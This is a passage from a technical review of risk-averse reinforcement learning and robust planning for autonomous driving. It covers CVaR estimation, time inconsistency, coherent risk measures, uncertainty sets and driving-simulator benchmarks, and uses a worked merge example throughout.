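| 0 | 37% | 9.8 | 3.96 | CREEP |
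| 1 | 37% | 29.8 | 5.92 | WAIT |
| 2 | 18% | 49.6 | 7.84 | WAIT |

More than a third of the batches would therefore push the policy toward the wrong action. Reducing the standard error for GO to 10% of its true CVaR would take about 45,000 merges. A simulator can supply that many, but the algorithm has to estimate the tail again after each policy update.

Several methods get more out of the same data. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, so *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* adds a quantile-based term to the training that lets the algorithm learn from every episode. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, to estimate the shape of the tail from moderately bad outcomes and extrapolate to losses rarer than any in the sample. This suits costs that grow smoothly, such as impact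 speed. It would not help in the merge example, because the next cost after 0 and 10 is 1000, which can't be predicted from the first two.

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, smooth the observed costs into a continuous curve before computing CVaR. Their error on a heavy-tailed test distribution fell as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000, but they caution that more samples may not make the estimated distribution much more accurate.

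### Critics that learn the whole distribution

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy. The critic is a network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. An ordinary critic estimates only the average return, while a distributional critic estimates the distribution of possible returns, often as a list of quantiles. With 32 quantiles and α = 0.25, the CVaR is the average of the lowest eight.

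Quantile regression trains such a critic by penalizing errors unequally. For the 5% quantile, an estimate that is too high is penalized 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 5% of returns fall below it. The critic learns from every step of every episode and can reuse old data, which makes this approach much more efficient than discarding most episodes. The training data must still include crashes, because a hazard that never occurs in the data does not affect the critic's estimates of the lowest quantiles.

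A second, less obvious weakness is that policies trained this way minimize neither the CVaR of the whole drive nor a CVaR applied step by step, according to an earlier result by Lim and Malik cited in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026). At each state, the policy optimizes the tail of the return still to come and ignores the reward accumulated so far.

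### Why the CVaR of a drive does not split into steps

Unlike expected cost, CVaR does not add up across the parts of a drive. The expected cost of two merges is the sum of their expected costs, which is why ordinary reinforcement learning can work backward through a drive one state at a time.

Suppose a drive contains two independent merges with the usual costs and probabilities, and α is 0.05. For each merge alone, WAIT is better, with a CVaR of 5 against 5.92 for CREEP. Over the whole drive, creeping twice is slightly better, with a CVaR of 9.94 against 10 for waiting twice. Over ten merges the gap is wider, with a CVaR of about 43 for creeping and 50 for waiting.

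Adding the two figures for CREEP gives 11.84, which is too high because it counts both merges as going badly in the same drive. Each merge falls into its own worst 5% one time in 20, but both do so in only one drive in 400. A nested objective, which applies CVaR again at every step to the remaining cost, overestimates the cost in the same way if the designer meant the worst 5% of drives. It gives 11.84 for creeping twice, so the policy waits. Muni and colleagues note that nested objectives let an algorithm work backward but often produce overly conservative policies and are difficult to interpret.

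The best policy creeps first and then chooses its second action based on the cost of the first merge, so creeping twice is not the best plan either. The best threshold v in the formula is 7, which works like a budget for the total cost of the drive.

| First merge | Cost so far | Left of the budget | Best second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other driver yields | 2 | 5 | WAIT |
| Holds speed | 4 | 3 | CREEP |
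| Closes the gap | 100 | nothing | GO |

This policy has a CVaR of 9.03. After a cost of 2, waiting uses up exactly the remaining budget. After a cost of 4, waiting would certainly exceed the budget, while creeping usually stays within it. After a cost of 100, the drive is in the worst 5% whatever happens next, so every further unit of cost counts in full and the policy takes the action with the lowest average cost.

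The traffic at the second merge is the same in all three rows, so a policy that observes only traffic cannot act differently across them. The last row should also concern a designer, because the car takes its boldest action right after its worst result. Someone who calculated the CVaR at that point, for the second merge alone, would choose WAIT. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best at the start is no longer best by the same measure partway through the drive.

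In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion that works backward anyway, letting the tail level change from step to step and making the current level part of the state. For a fixed policy, it gives the right CVaR by finding the most damaging way to divide the tail among the possible next states. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows by counterexample that the recursion can fail when used to find the best policy. It optimizes later actions separately for each division of the tail, but a real policy must be fixed before the tail is divided, so the calculated value can be better than any policy achieves.

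Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failure to an evaluation error in which the recursion computes the wrong CVaR for the policy it returns. They also construct a problem in which no single policy is best for every starting tail level.

In step-by-step methods, α no longer has its stated meaning, though the resulting policies may still drive well. A designer who trains such a method at α = 0.05 should measure the worst 5% of complete test drives before making claims about them.

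### A budget in the state

Adding the remaining budget to the policy's observations removes the problem. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this enlarged state in 2011. With the threshold v fixed, the policy only has to minimize the average overrun, E[(L − v)₊], and its best action depends only on the traffic state and the remaining budget. An outer search then finds the best v.

The drawback is that the policy receives no feedback until the end of the drive, when it learns the total overrun. Muni and colleagues spread this feedback over the drive. In terms of costs, and leaving out discounting, a step that costs c when the remaining budget is b brings a charge of

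(c − b)₊ − (−b)₊

The new method penalizes each step by the amount it adds to the overrun. If the budget is 10 and four steps have costs of 6, 3, 5 and 2, the older method assigns penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 6. The new one assigns 0, 0, 4 and 2, which adds up to the same total but shows which steps increased the overrun.

The change also fixes a mathematical defect. The usual way to solve such a problem is to update a table of estimated values repeatedly until it stops changing. Muni and colleagues prove that, with the older feedback, this works only for a narrow class of unbounded starting values. The only bounded table that the update leaves unchanged is zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions. With the new feedback, each update multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, from any bounded starting point.

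The budget can take any value, so their algorithms round it to a grid. The error bound grows as α shrinks because it includes the rounding error divided by α. With a discount factor of 0.99, 5,000 grid points and α = 0.05, the bound allows an error of about 80% of the largest possible return. In practice, the upper and lower estimates got closer together as the grid became finer, so the bound is probably very loose.

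The test was a small grid world in which a robot is penalized 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. One training run produced policies for every tail level α from 0.01 to 1. Each had its own starting budget, so the result does not conflict with Godbout and Durand's. At small α, the robot entered fewer craters and had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. It switched to a longer, safer route at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6.

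This is a sound foundation, but Muni and colleagues tested it only on problems small enough to solve with a table, and they leave neural networks to later work. The method would also help less in driving than in the grid world. Penalties from craters add up over a run, whereas a crash usually ends the run, so the feedback arrives at nearly the same moment under either method. Spreading out the feedback also doesn't make crashes more common in the data.

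### Risk-averse training in driving simulators

The driving experiments below all omit the budget. The earliest is from *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), which added a variance penalty to adversarial training instead of using CVaR.

The car drove alone around an oval track in the racing simulator TORCS. After every ten steps by the policy, the adversary controlled the same car for one step. One network produced ten estimates of each action's value, and the policy chose actions by the average estimate minus 0.1 times the variance among the ten. The adversary used the opposite rule and preferred actions with high variance, so the game remained zero-sum. The adversary joined only after 550,000 steps, because an adversary present from the start kept the policy from earning any reward.

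| Training | Crash score, undisturbed | Crash score, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no disturbances | −0.90 | −2.5 |
| Random disturbances | −0.10 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbances, variance penalty | −0.09 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, variance terms for both sides | −0.08 | −0.1 |

A score of zero means no crashes. In tests against a trained adversary, the variance penalty made a large difference to the policy that had trained against an adversary, but almost none to the policy that had trained with only random disturbances. Pan and colleagues made the policy avoid uncertain situations and the adversary seek them at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. The scores are also averages of each method's best results, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. Variance is a crude measure of risk because it counts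 unexpectedly good outcomes as much as bad ones. Here it measures disagreement among the ten estimates, which reflects a lack of data more than road hazards.

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) replaced variance with CVaR and trained a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off road. It trains several distributional critics separately and pools their predictions before taking the CVaR. If only one critic predicts a rollover, the average return barely changes but the CVaR falls sharply. RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only where the pooled CVaR supports going faster. The paper's α is one minus the α used here, so its 0.9 means the worst tenth of outcomes.

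On a figure-eight course, the car failed twice during training, compared with four times under a standard algorithm, and its final lap was faster (5.2 seconds versus 5.9). The difference in failures is too small to mean much. The simulated tests are better evidence because they counted rollovers over 250,000 training steps and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
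|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without disagreement among critics | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Caution did not reduce speed here. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer crashes in the data, the networks use less of their capacity to fit extreme outcomes. However, performance dropped steeply when they narrowed the tail to the worst 5% or less. They acknowledge that CVaR is time-inconsistent and settle for the best policy that does not depend on past costs. None of these tests included traffic, so they concern the limits of grip and balance, not other people's behavior.

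*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to drive through traffic at simulated intersections without signals. Five distributional critics estimate the return, and the policy maximizes their average CVaR at α = 0.25. A safety filter then changes the chosen acceleration and steering as little as possible while keeping the car from closing in too fast on other vehicles or the road edge. The filter loosens when the critics agree and their tails are narrow, and tightens when uncertainty is unusually high.

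The policies were trained on ordinary intersection tasks. One test used random destinations at normal traffic density, and another used left turns across traffic 50% denser than normal. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a car counts as frozen if it runs out of time.

| Method | Violations, random destinations | Violations, dense left turn | Frozen, dense left turn | Speed, dense left turn (m/s) |
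|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble critics, average return | 15.2% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 8.1 |
| CVaR critics, no filter | 10.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% | 7.5 |
| Filter of fixed strictness | 4.6% | 3.4% | 88.1% | 3.2 |
| CVaR critics and adaptive filter | 4.5% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 6.7 |

In dense traffic, the CVaR critics reduced violations by 13 percentage points, and the adaptive filter reduced them by almost 8 more. The 13-point reduction is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, and the average-return policy's violation rate had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points across runs. A policy that maximized average return using a single distributional critic had a violation rate of 21.6%, so some of the reduction may come from learning the return distribution rather than from optimizing its worst outcomes.

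Li and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 1. Smaller values generally reduced violations, but at very small values the car treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze, like the WAIT extreme in the merge example. They chose 0.25 as the best compromise. At that level, a one-in-a-thousand hazard makes up only 0.4% of the tail, so the policy learns mostly from fairly common problems. The other cars in the simulation look two seconds ahead and yield according to priority, so the training doesn't include drivers who fail to look.

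### Ranking plans while the car drives

A planner can also apply CVaR at run time, without changing how it generates plans. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from DrivoR, an existing planner that turns camera images into 64 candidate trajectories and picks the one with the best predicted score. RiSE-Drive keeps DrivoR's candidates but replaces the scoring.

For each candidate, a network imagines four ways in which the scene could develop and predicts a long-term outcome for each. It summarizes the outcomes as ten quantiles, and the worst two give the CVaR at α = 0.2. The final score is

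½ × average + ½ × CVaR − 0.1 × spread

where a higher score is better and the spread is the standard deviation over the four futures.

| Scoring | NAVSIM-v1 | NAVSIM-v2, hard scenes | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.1 | 48.3 | 35.7 |
| RiSE-Drive without the risk ranking | 93.9 | 50.6 | not reported |
| RiSE-Drive | 94.2 | 51.3 | 39.5 |

All three benchmarks score driving from 0 to 100. The first plays out each plan in recorded traffic that does not react. The second repeats the test from slightly altered positions. The third, HUGSIM, lets the planner drive continuously through reconstructed scenes, where errors can build up. The HUGSIM score rose most on the scenarios rated extreme, from 32.5 to 39.2.

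Most of the improvement comes from predicting several futures rather than from CVaR. The risk ranking added 0.3 points on the first benchmark and 0.7 on the second, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, which is needed to judge such small differences. With four equally weighted futures, the worst 20% of outcomes also lies entirely within the worst future, so the CVaR target for a scene is the minimax result over the four. A one-in-a-thousand event is either left out or treated as one of the four, with a probability of a quarter.

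Training for CVaR can teach a policy new behavior, such as slowing down early enough to keep its options open, but changing α usually requires retraining. Ranking works with an existing planner, but it can only choose among the plans that planner proposes. If all 64 candidates enter the gap, ranking selects the least bad way of entering it. Ranking also starts afresh at every planning step and considers only the tail of the current plan's outcomes. Choosing the plan with the best tail at each step does not minimize the CVaR of the whole drive, for the same reason that the two merges could not be settled separately.

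*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) falls between the two. Its planner penalizes the CVaR of safety-gap violations over sampled futures, and training backpropagates the error through the planner into the network that predicts those futures. The predictions therefore improve where they affect the plan. A designer would need to check that they remain accurate, since training also rewards predictions that lead the planner to a good score even if they are wrong.

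### A hazard with no recorded crash

CVaR guards against bad outcomes under a given probability distribution. When that distribution is estimated from limited data, its tail can look empty because the outcomes that belong there haven't been observed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) shows the consequences in a small driving task.

A car has to reach a target cell on a grid. The short route crosses three hazard cells and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, which corresponds to a 10% chance in each cell if the three are alike and independent. It still beats the long, safe detour on average reward. The car plans from a fixed dataset in which ordinary cells appear often and each hazard cell appears k times. Löhr and colleagues compare three ways of planning:

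- Maximizing average reward under the observed crash frequencies sends the car through the hazard at every k.
- Minimizing CVaR under the same frequencies also sends it through while k is small. If the data contain no crash, the estimated crash probability is zero, and the short route appears to have no bad tail at all.
- Minimizing CVaR under the worst plausible crash probabilities sends the car around the hazard at every k, with no crashes.

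The second result is the main objection to relying on CVaR alone. After ten observations of a hazard cell, there is a 35% chance that no crash has been recorded there. In that case, lowering α does not help, because even the worst outcome in the estimated distribution is harmless.

The remedy replaces each estimated probability with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities that the data leave plausible. A value belongs to the set if it makes the observations at least a certain fraction as likely as the best-fitting value does. For a cell with k safe crossings and no crash, the plausible crash probabilities run from zero up to

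1 − a^(1/k)

where a is the chosen fraction. At a = 0.05, the upper end is 26% after ten crossings and 3% after a hundred. The planner then chooses the route with the smallest average overrun, (L − v)₊, under the worst probabilities in these ranges. This is an uncertainty set of the reversed KL kind described earlier, which leaves room for events that the data do not contain. The designer has two settings, one for how much bad luck to guard against and another for how much ignorance.

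The same calculation corrects the merge example. In a log of 1,000 merges with no gap-closing driver, minimizing plain CVaR at α = 0.05 selected CREEP, with a CVaR of 3.96. At a = 0.05, that log is still consistent with a probability of up to 0.003 that a driver closes the gap. At that probability, the CVaR of CREEP is 9.76, and the policy waits. The policy could creep only after about 5,800 merges without such a driver.

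The driving task favors the remedy because the hazard is dangerous enough for CVaR to reject it even when the probabilities are known, so the cautious planner is right at every k. Löhr and colleagues do not include a safe cell that the data seldom cover, where the same caution would cause needless detours. Real roads have many unfamiliar but harmless places, and a policy that avoided all of them would hardly move. Their method also requires that a crash already be on the list of possible outcomes, with a cost assigned to it. RACER uses disagreement among critics for a similar purpose and needs no such list, but it offers no protection if every critic misses the same hazard.

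## When a tail-risk objective and an uncertainty set are the same

Minimizing CVaR at a tail level of 0.05 selects the same policy as minimizing average loss against an adversary that can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely as in the nominal model. A designer who trusts the model but fears bad luck can therefore end up with the same policy as one who distrusts the model. This equivalence holds for a family of risk measures, each with its own uncertainty set.

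### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure is a rule that reduces a plan's possible costs and their probabilities to one number. According to Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a coherent risk measure meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: a plan that costs at least as much as another whatever happens is at least as risky.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of 5 raises the risk by 5.
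- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two plans together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

The ordinary average and CVaR meet all four. Value-at-risk fails subadditivity. At α = 0.05, GO has a value-at-risk of 0 because its cost is 0 in 95% of merges, but the total cost of going in two independent merges has a value-at-risk of 10. The average plus a variance penalty fails monotonicity. If the penalty is 0.1 times the variance, a plan with a cost of 0 or 100, each equally likely, scores 300, while a plan with a cost of always 100 scores 100.

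For every coherent risk measure ρ there is a set Q of probability distributions such that, for any cost L,

ρ(L) = max over p in Q of E_p[L]

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit this duality theorem to Artzner and colleagues (1999) and Delbaen (2002). The theorem also requires a continuity condition, which always holds when there are finitely many outcomes.

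A worst-case average is coherent. It is subadditive, for example, because an adversary that must choose one distribution for two plans together can do no more damage than one that chooses separately for each. Conversely, given a coherent risk measure, let Q be the set of all distributions under which no plan's expected cost exceeds its risk measure. By convex geometry, each plan's expected cost equals its risk measure under at least one distribution in Q.

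### The set behind CVaR

For CVaR, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the set as

Q = { p : pᵢ ≤ p̂ᵢ / α for every outcome i }

At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply each nominal probability by up to 20. Against GO, it raises the chance of a closed gap from 0.001 to 0.02 and the chance that the other driver holds speed from 0.049 to 0.98. These add up to 1, so the chance that the other driver yields falls to 0. The expected cost is 0.02 × 1000 + 0.98 × 10 = 29.8, which is the CVaR of GO.

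The limit is on how much each probability can be multiplied, so a probability of zero stays zero. Godbout and Durand describe 1/α as a "perturbation budget" that affects only events with nonzero probability. This is why lowering α did not help earlier, when the data contained no crash.

Osogami objects in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that this set gives good outcomes no weight when α is small, as happens here with yielding. A weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels avoids this and is still coherent. For example, half the ordinary average plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2 corresponds to an adversary that can at most triple any outcome's nominal probability and can cut it by at most half.

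### Entropic risk

Charging the adversary for KL divergence, instead of limiting it, gives the robust cost derived earlier for exponential reweighting:

τ ln E[ exp(c / τ) ]

This is entropic risk. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the average of exp(c/τ), an older objective called expected exponential utility. Osogami writes γ for 1/τ, and his formula for the equivalence mistakenly multiplies the divergence by γ, when his own definition of entropic risk requires 1/γ. At a temperature of τ = 200, the correct weight is 200. The formula's weight of 0.005 would barely penalize divergence and would turn the objective into minimax.

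Entropic risk is not coherent because it fails positive homogeneity. At a temperature of 200, GO has an entropic risk of 27.9, and doubling every cost raises it to about 627.

A limit on KL divergence restores coherence. The worst average over all models with a divergence of at most ln(1/α) is called entropic value-at-risk. It is never lower than CVaR at the same α, because its set contains the CVaR set. The next table shows how much larger its set can be, with a total variation set for comparison.

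| Uncertainty set | Highest chance of a closed gap if the nominal chance is 0.001 | If it is one in a million | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Entropic value-at-risk, α = 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Total variation, radius 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

All three protect against very different hazards, though each is a defensible way to be cautious and two share a tail level. The shape of the uncertainty set therefore matters more than whether the designer calls the method risk-sensitive or robust.

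### One budget for the whole drive

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the result for CVaR to sequences of decisions. An adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor, and the product of the factors along any trajectory can be at most 1/α. The worst expected cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the total cost. This equivalence holds for any fixed policy, so the flaw in the paper's recursion for finding the best policy does not affect it.

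Osogami had earlier analyzed the nested objective, which applies CVaR at every step. It corresponds to an adversary that can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular. For two merges at α = 0.05, this adversary can make a drive in which both merges go badly 400 times as likely, while the adversary of Chow and colleagues can make it only 20 times as likely. This is why creeping twice had a nested CVaR of 11.84 but a CVaR of 9.94.

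The budget also measures how much model error a CVaR policy can withstand. Suppose a designer trains for the CVaR of a whole drive at α = 0.05. If no trajectory is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the nominal model, the average real cost is at most the calculated CVaR. One badly misjudged merge could use up the factor of 20. If the model errs in the same direction at each of ten merges, perhaps because it was built for a city with more patient drivers, a drive in which all ten go badly stays within the budget only if each error is below a factor of about 1.35. At the same α, the policy therefore tolerates less error per merge on a longer drive.

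Entropic risk is easier to handle over multiple steps. Osogami shows that its penalty for a whole drive is the sum of the expected KL penalties at each step. Without discounting, an algorithm can therefore minimize the entropic risk of the total cost by working backward one step at a time, without adding the remaining budget to the state.

Chow and colleagues tested robustness on a grid with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going to a random neighboring cell. They computed policies on the original map, then moved each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs over 20 altered maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, while a CVaR policy with α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was 4% higher.

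The theorem does not explain this result, though. A moved obstacle causes crashes in a cell that was empty on the original map. Crashes there had zero nominal probability, so the altered maps lie outside the CVaR set. More likely, the cautious policy kept its distance from obstacles in case it slipped, and that distance also helped when the obstacles moved.

### Dislike of harm or doubt about the model

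Economists have faced the same ambiguity in explaining stock returns. QuantEcon's lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes a model by Thomas Tallarini that fitted the data only with a risk-aversion parameter of about 50 or 75, depending on how consumption grows in the model. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high values in people's investment or insurance choices. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in the paper of the same name, reinterpreted the parameter as doubt about the probability model. Both interpretations lead to the same choices, but they call for different evidence. Barillas and colleagues set the parameter by asking how often someone with the available data would confuse the nominal model with the worst-case one.

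That check is also useful for driving policies. At α = 0.05, the worst model for GO has no yielding drivers, so a log with even one yielding driver rules it out. A designer with such a log has to justify this tail level by judging that the harm would be unacceptable, not by claiming that the worst model might be true.

If α represented doubt, it would have to be much higher. With a log of 1,000 merges and a 10% chance of confusing the two models, the factor would be about 1.4, so α would be about 0.72 and the policy would go. But the same log doesn't rule out that the chance of a closed gap is twice as high, in which case CREEP is better. CVaR applies the same limit to every probability, although data let us estimate the probability of common behavior much more precisely than that of rare behavior. A set built from a separate confidence limit for each behavior would better represent ignorance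 about rare drivers.

An uncertainty set can shrink as observations accumulate, but a tail level chosen because crashes are unacceptable should stay the same, since more data doesn't make a crash less harmful.

### Counting the same caution twice

A designer can also minimize the worst CVaR at tail level α over an uncertainty set. Ni and Lai show that if the set allows each probability to rise by a factor of up to K, this worst CVaR equals the ordinary CVaR at tail level α/K.

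Suppose α is 0.2 and K is 4. With either setting alone, the policy chooses CREEP. Together they amount to a tail level of 0.05, and the policy chooses WAIT. WAIT is the right choice if the designer dislikes crashes enough to set α to 0.2 and also believes they could be four times as common as estimated. But if the designer had already lowered α to 0.2 because they distrusted the model, adding K = 4 counts the same distrust twice.

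For a sequence of decisions, the formula holds only if the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole trajectory by at most K. Ni and Lai also apply it when the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to K at every step, but the results of Osogami and of Chow and colleagues imply that these factors compound. With K = 2, the combined factor could reach 1,024 over ten steps.

### A set that widens when the car is unsure

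*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) combines CVaR with an uncertainty set that adapts to each obstacle. Its planner steers around stationary obstacles, using a network that estimates their positions from camera and lidar data. The network uses evidential deep learning, which means it outputs a distribution over possible bell curves for each position. The uncertainty set contains the bell curves in the most plausible 90% of that distribution, so it is larger for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones.

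The planner requires the worst CVaR in the set to indicate a safe distance, at a tail level of 0.1. To make this fast enough to compute, it enlarges the obstacle along each axis by

½ (μ_max − μ_min) + 1.755 σ_max

where μ_min and μ_max are the lowest and highest plausible average positions, σ_max is the largest plausible standard deviation, and 1.755 is the average of the worst tenth of a standard bell curve. The first term covers doubt about where the obstacle is centered. The second covers scatter around the center, with some extra margin in case the network underestimates that scatter.

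Ham and Ahn ran each method 100 times in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the familiar scenario, the obstacle was a car and the lidar was at the height used in training. In the unfamiliar one, the obstacle was a motorcycle, although the network had trained only on cars, and the lidar was at a different height. No method caused a collision in the familiar scenario.

| Method | Reached goal, familiar | Reached goal, unfamiliar | Collided, unfamiliar |
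|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR alone | 93% | 72% | 28% |
| Worst CVaR, fixed Wasserstein set | 29% | 65% | 2% |
| Worst CVaR, set that widens | 100% | 95% | 2% |

CVaR alone relied on a distribution that was wrong for the motorcycle, and adjusting the tail level can't be expected to fix that kind of error. Adding an uncertainty set of fixed size prevented most of the collisions, but the car often failed to reach its goal, even when the obstacle was familiar. An adaptive set kept the collision rate low without causing these frequent failures.

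Some of the advantage may come from how the fixed-set method was set up. Ham and Ahn attribute its failures partly to the numerical approximation it used, and they tested only one radius. They did not test the adaptive set with an ordinary average in place of CVaR, so the experiment doesn't show that both layers were necessary. The obstacles did not move, so the results concern errors in perception rather than in predicting drivers. The method also depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty, since a wrong output with low estimated uncertainty would produce a small set in the wrong place.

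Even so, the design has separate settings for ignorance and bad luck, as the credal-set method did. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for errors in a car's own motion model. It builds a Wasserstein set from measured errors and separately limits the probability of coming too close to an obstacle.

Stacking is justified when the designer can set α and K separately in this way. In the merge example, a designer might choose α = 0.2 as if the nominal model were exact, then take K from the data. The policy would wait if K were above about 3.1 and creep if it were below. More data would bring K closer to 1, but the policy would never go, because GO has a CVaR of 7.45 at α = 0.2 even if the nominal model is exact.

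## Adversaries that mix dangerous and ordinary behavior

At a tail level of 0.05, CVaR gives no weight to the 95% of drivers who yield. A designer who finds this too extreme can let the adversary act dangerously in a fixed share of encounters and use the nominal model for the rest. Averaging over this mixture makes a planner more cautious than the nominal model alone would, while ordinary drivers still affect its choices. Testers use mixtures to simulate danger far more often than it occurs, then correct the results for the difference in frequency.

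### Steering predictions toward a collision

Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, build the mixture while the car drives. Their nominal model is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. They trained it on about 160,000 recorded nuPlan scenes to predict the paths of surrounding road users. Planning then works as follows:

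1. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed proposes a set of plans that differ in target speed and position across the lane.
2. For each plan, the diffusion model generates two ordinary predictions.
3. It generates eight more for the same plan, with a nudge at each denoising step. The program finds the road user who comes closest to the plan and nudges the prediction to reduce the average distance between that person's path and the car's.
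4. The planner averages each plan's cost over the ten predictions and chooses the plan with the lowest average.

The nudged predictions approximately follow the distribution

p_adv(y) ∝ p̂(y) exp(−λ L(y, plan))

where y is the predicted traffic, L is the average distance and λ is the strength of the nudge. This is the exponential reweighting used in ADV-0, with closeness to the car in place of a low return. The factor p̂(y) keeps the dangerous paths fairly realistic. (The paper's formula for the nudge lacks a minus sign, so a literal copy would push the paths apart.) Because the program steers the predictions against each plan separately, it needs no library of dangerous scenes.

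### Jaywalkers and a red light

In the first test, a pedestrian standing at the roadside either runs or walks slowly across the road. The car has to brake for the runner, but it should speed up slightly and pass before the slow walker, because braking gives the walker time to step into its lane. The second test adds several vehicles that drive normally, and in the third, another vehicle runs a red light. Scores range from 0 to 100, and the car gets zero if it is at fault in a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress.

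| Planner | Runner | Slow walker | With other vehicles | Red light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 53.3 | 82.8 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| Average cost | 59.2 | 100 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 68.3 | 100 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| No predicted collisions allowed | 74.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
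| Up to 10% predicted collisions | 71.3 | 100 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Mixture | 74.2 | 100 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

The mixture planner has the best overall score, 3.1 points above CVaR, though the two tie on the red light. Zhao and Soatto attribute the lead to the mixture because they think risk measures such as CVaR can put "little to no weight" on normal behavior, which makes the car too cautious.

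The worst-case planner fits that description. It did best against the runner and lost half the available points against the slow walker. The CVaR planner does not fit it, because it scored perfectly against the slow walker, as the mixture planner did, and lost its points against the runner, where more caution would have helped.

A more likely explanation is that the planners used different predictions. Apart from the constant-velocity planner, every alternative sampled only from the normal model, which underestimates how often people run into the road. CVaR can only reweight the outcomes it is given. For each plan, the program steered eight of the mixture planner's ten predictions toward a collision. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of steering predictions toward collisions. Scoring the same ten predictions with CVaR would test the scoring rule itself.

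The settings also contradict the claim. For GO in the merge example, yielding drivers keep 90% of the weight under CVaR at α = 0.5, but 19% under a mixture with 80% dangerous behavior. The claim is correct only at much smaller tail levels, such as α = 0.05.

A test on the single-pedestrian scenes that varied the share of predictions steered toward dangerous behavior gives better support for keeping some ordinary behavior. The score rose from 79.6 with no steered predictions to 87.1 with a share of 0.6 or 0.8, then dropped to 62.1 when all the predictions were steered. It is unknown whether steered predictions worsen driving in everyday traffic. Zhao and Soatto report no score for their planner on the standard nuPlan benchmark, which they left out because the other planners all score between 91 and 92 on it.

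### A worst case with a floor

Suppose the adversary controls a share w of encounters and can do anything on the designer's list in them, while the other drivers follow the nominal model p̂. The possible traffic models form the set

P = { (1 − w) p̂ + w q : q is any distribution over the listed behaviors }

which statisticians call a contamination set. The worst expected cost over this set is

(1 − w) E_p̂[c] + w max c

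The first term does not depend on q, and the adversary maximizes the second by always choosing the highest-cost behavior. Averaging over a mixture with weight w on that behavior is therefore a distributionally robust method. Under every model in the set, each behavior i has a probability of at least (1 − w)p̂ᵢ, whereas the set behind CVaR places an upper bound on each probability. A contamination set also lets the adversary use listed behaviors that have zero probability under the nominal model, up to a total probability of w.

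In the merge example with w = 0.01, the robust costs are

- GO: 0.99 × 1.49 + 0.01 × 1000 = 11.5
- CREEP: 0.99 × 2.196 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.2
- WAIT: 5

The policy goes when w is below about 0.0008, creeps when w is between about 0.0008 and 0.029, and waits when w is higher. These thresholds nearly match those for total variation because in both cases the adversary takes most of its probability from yielding drivers.

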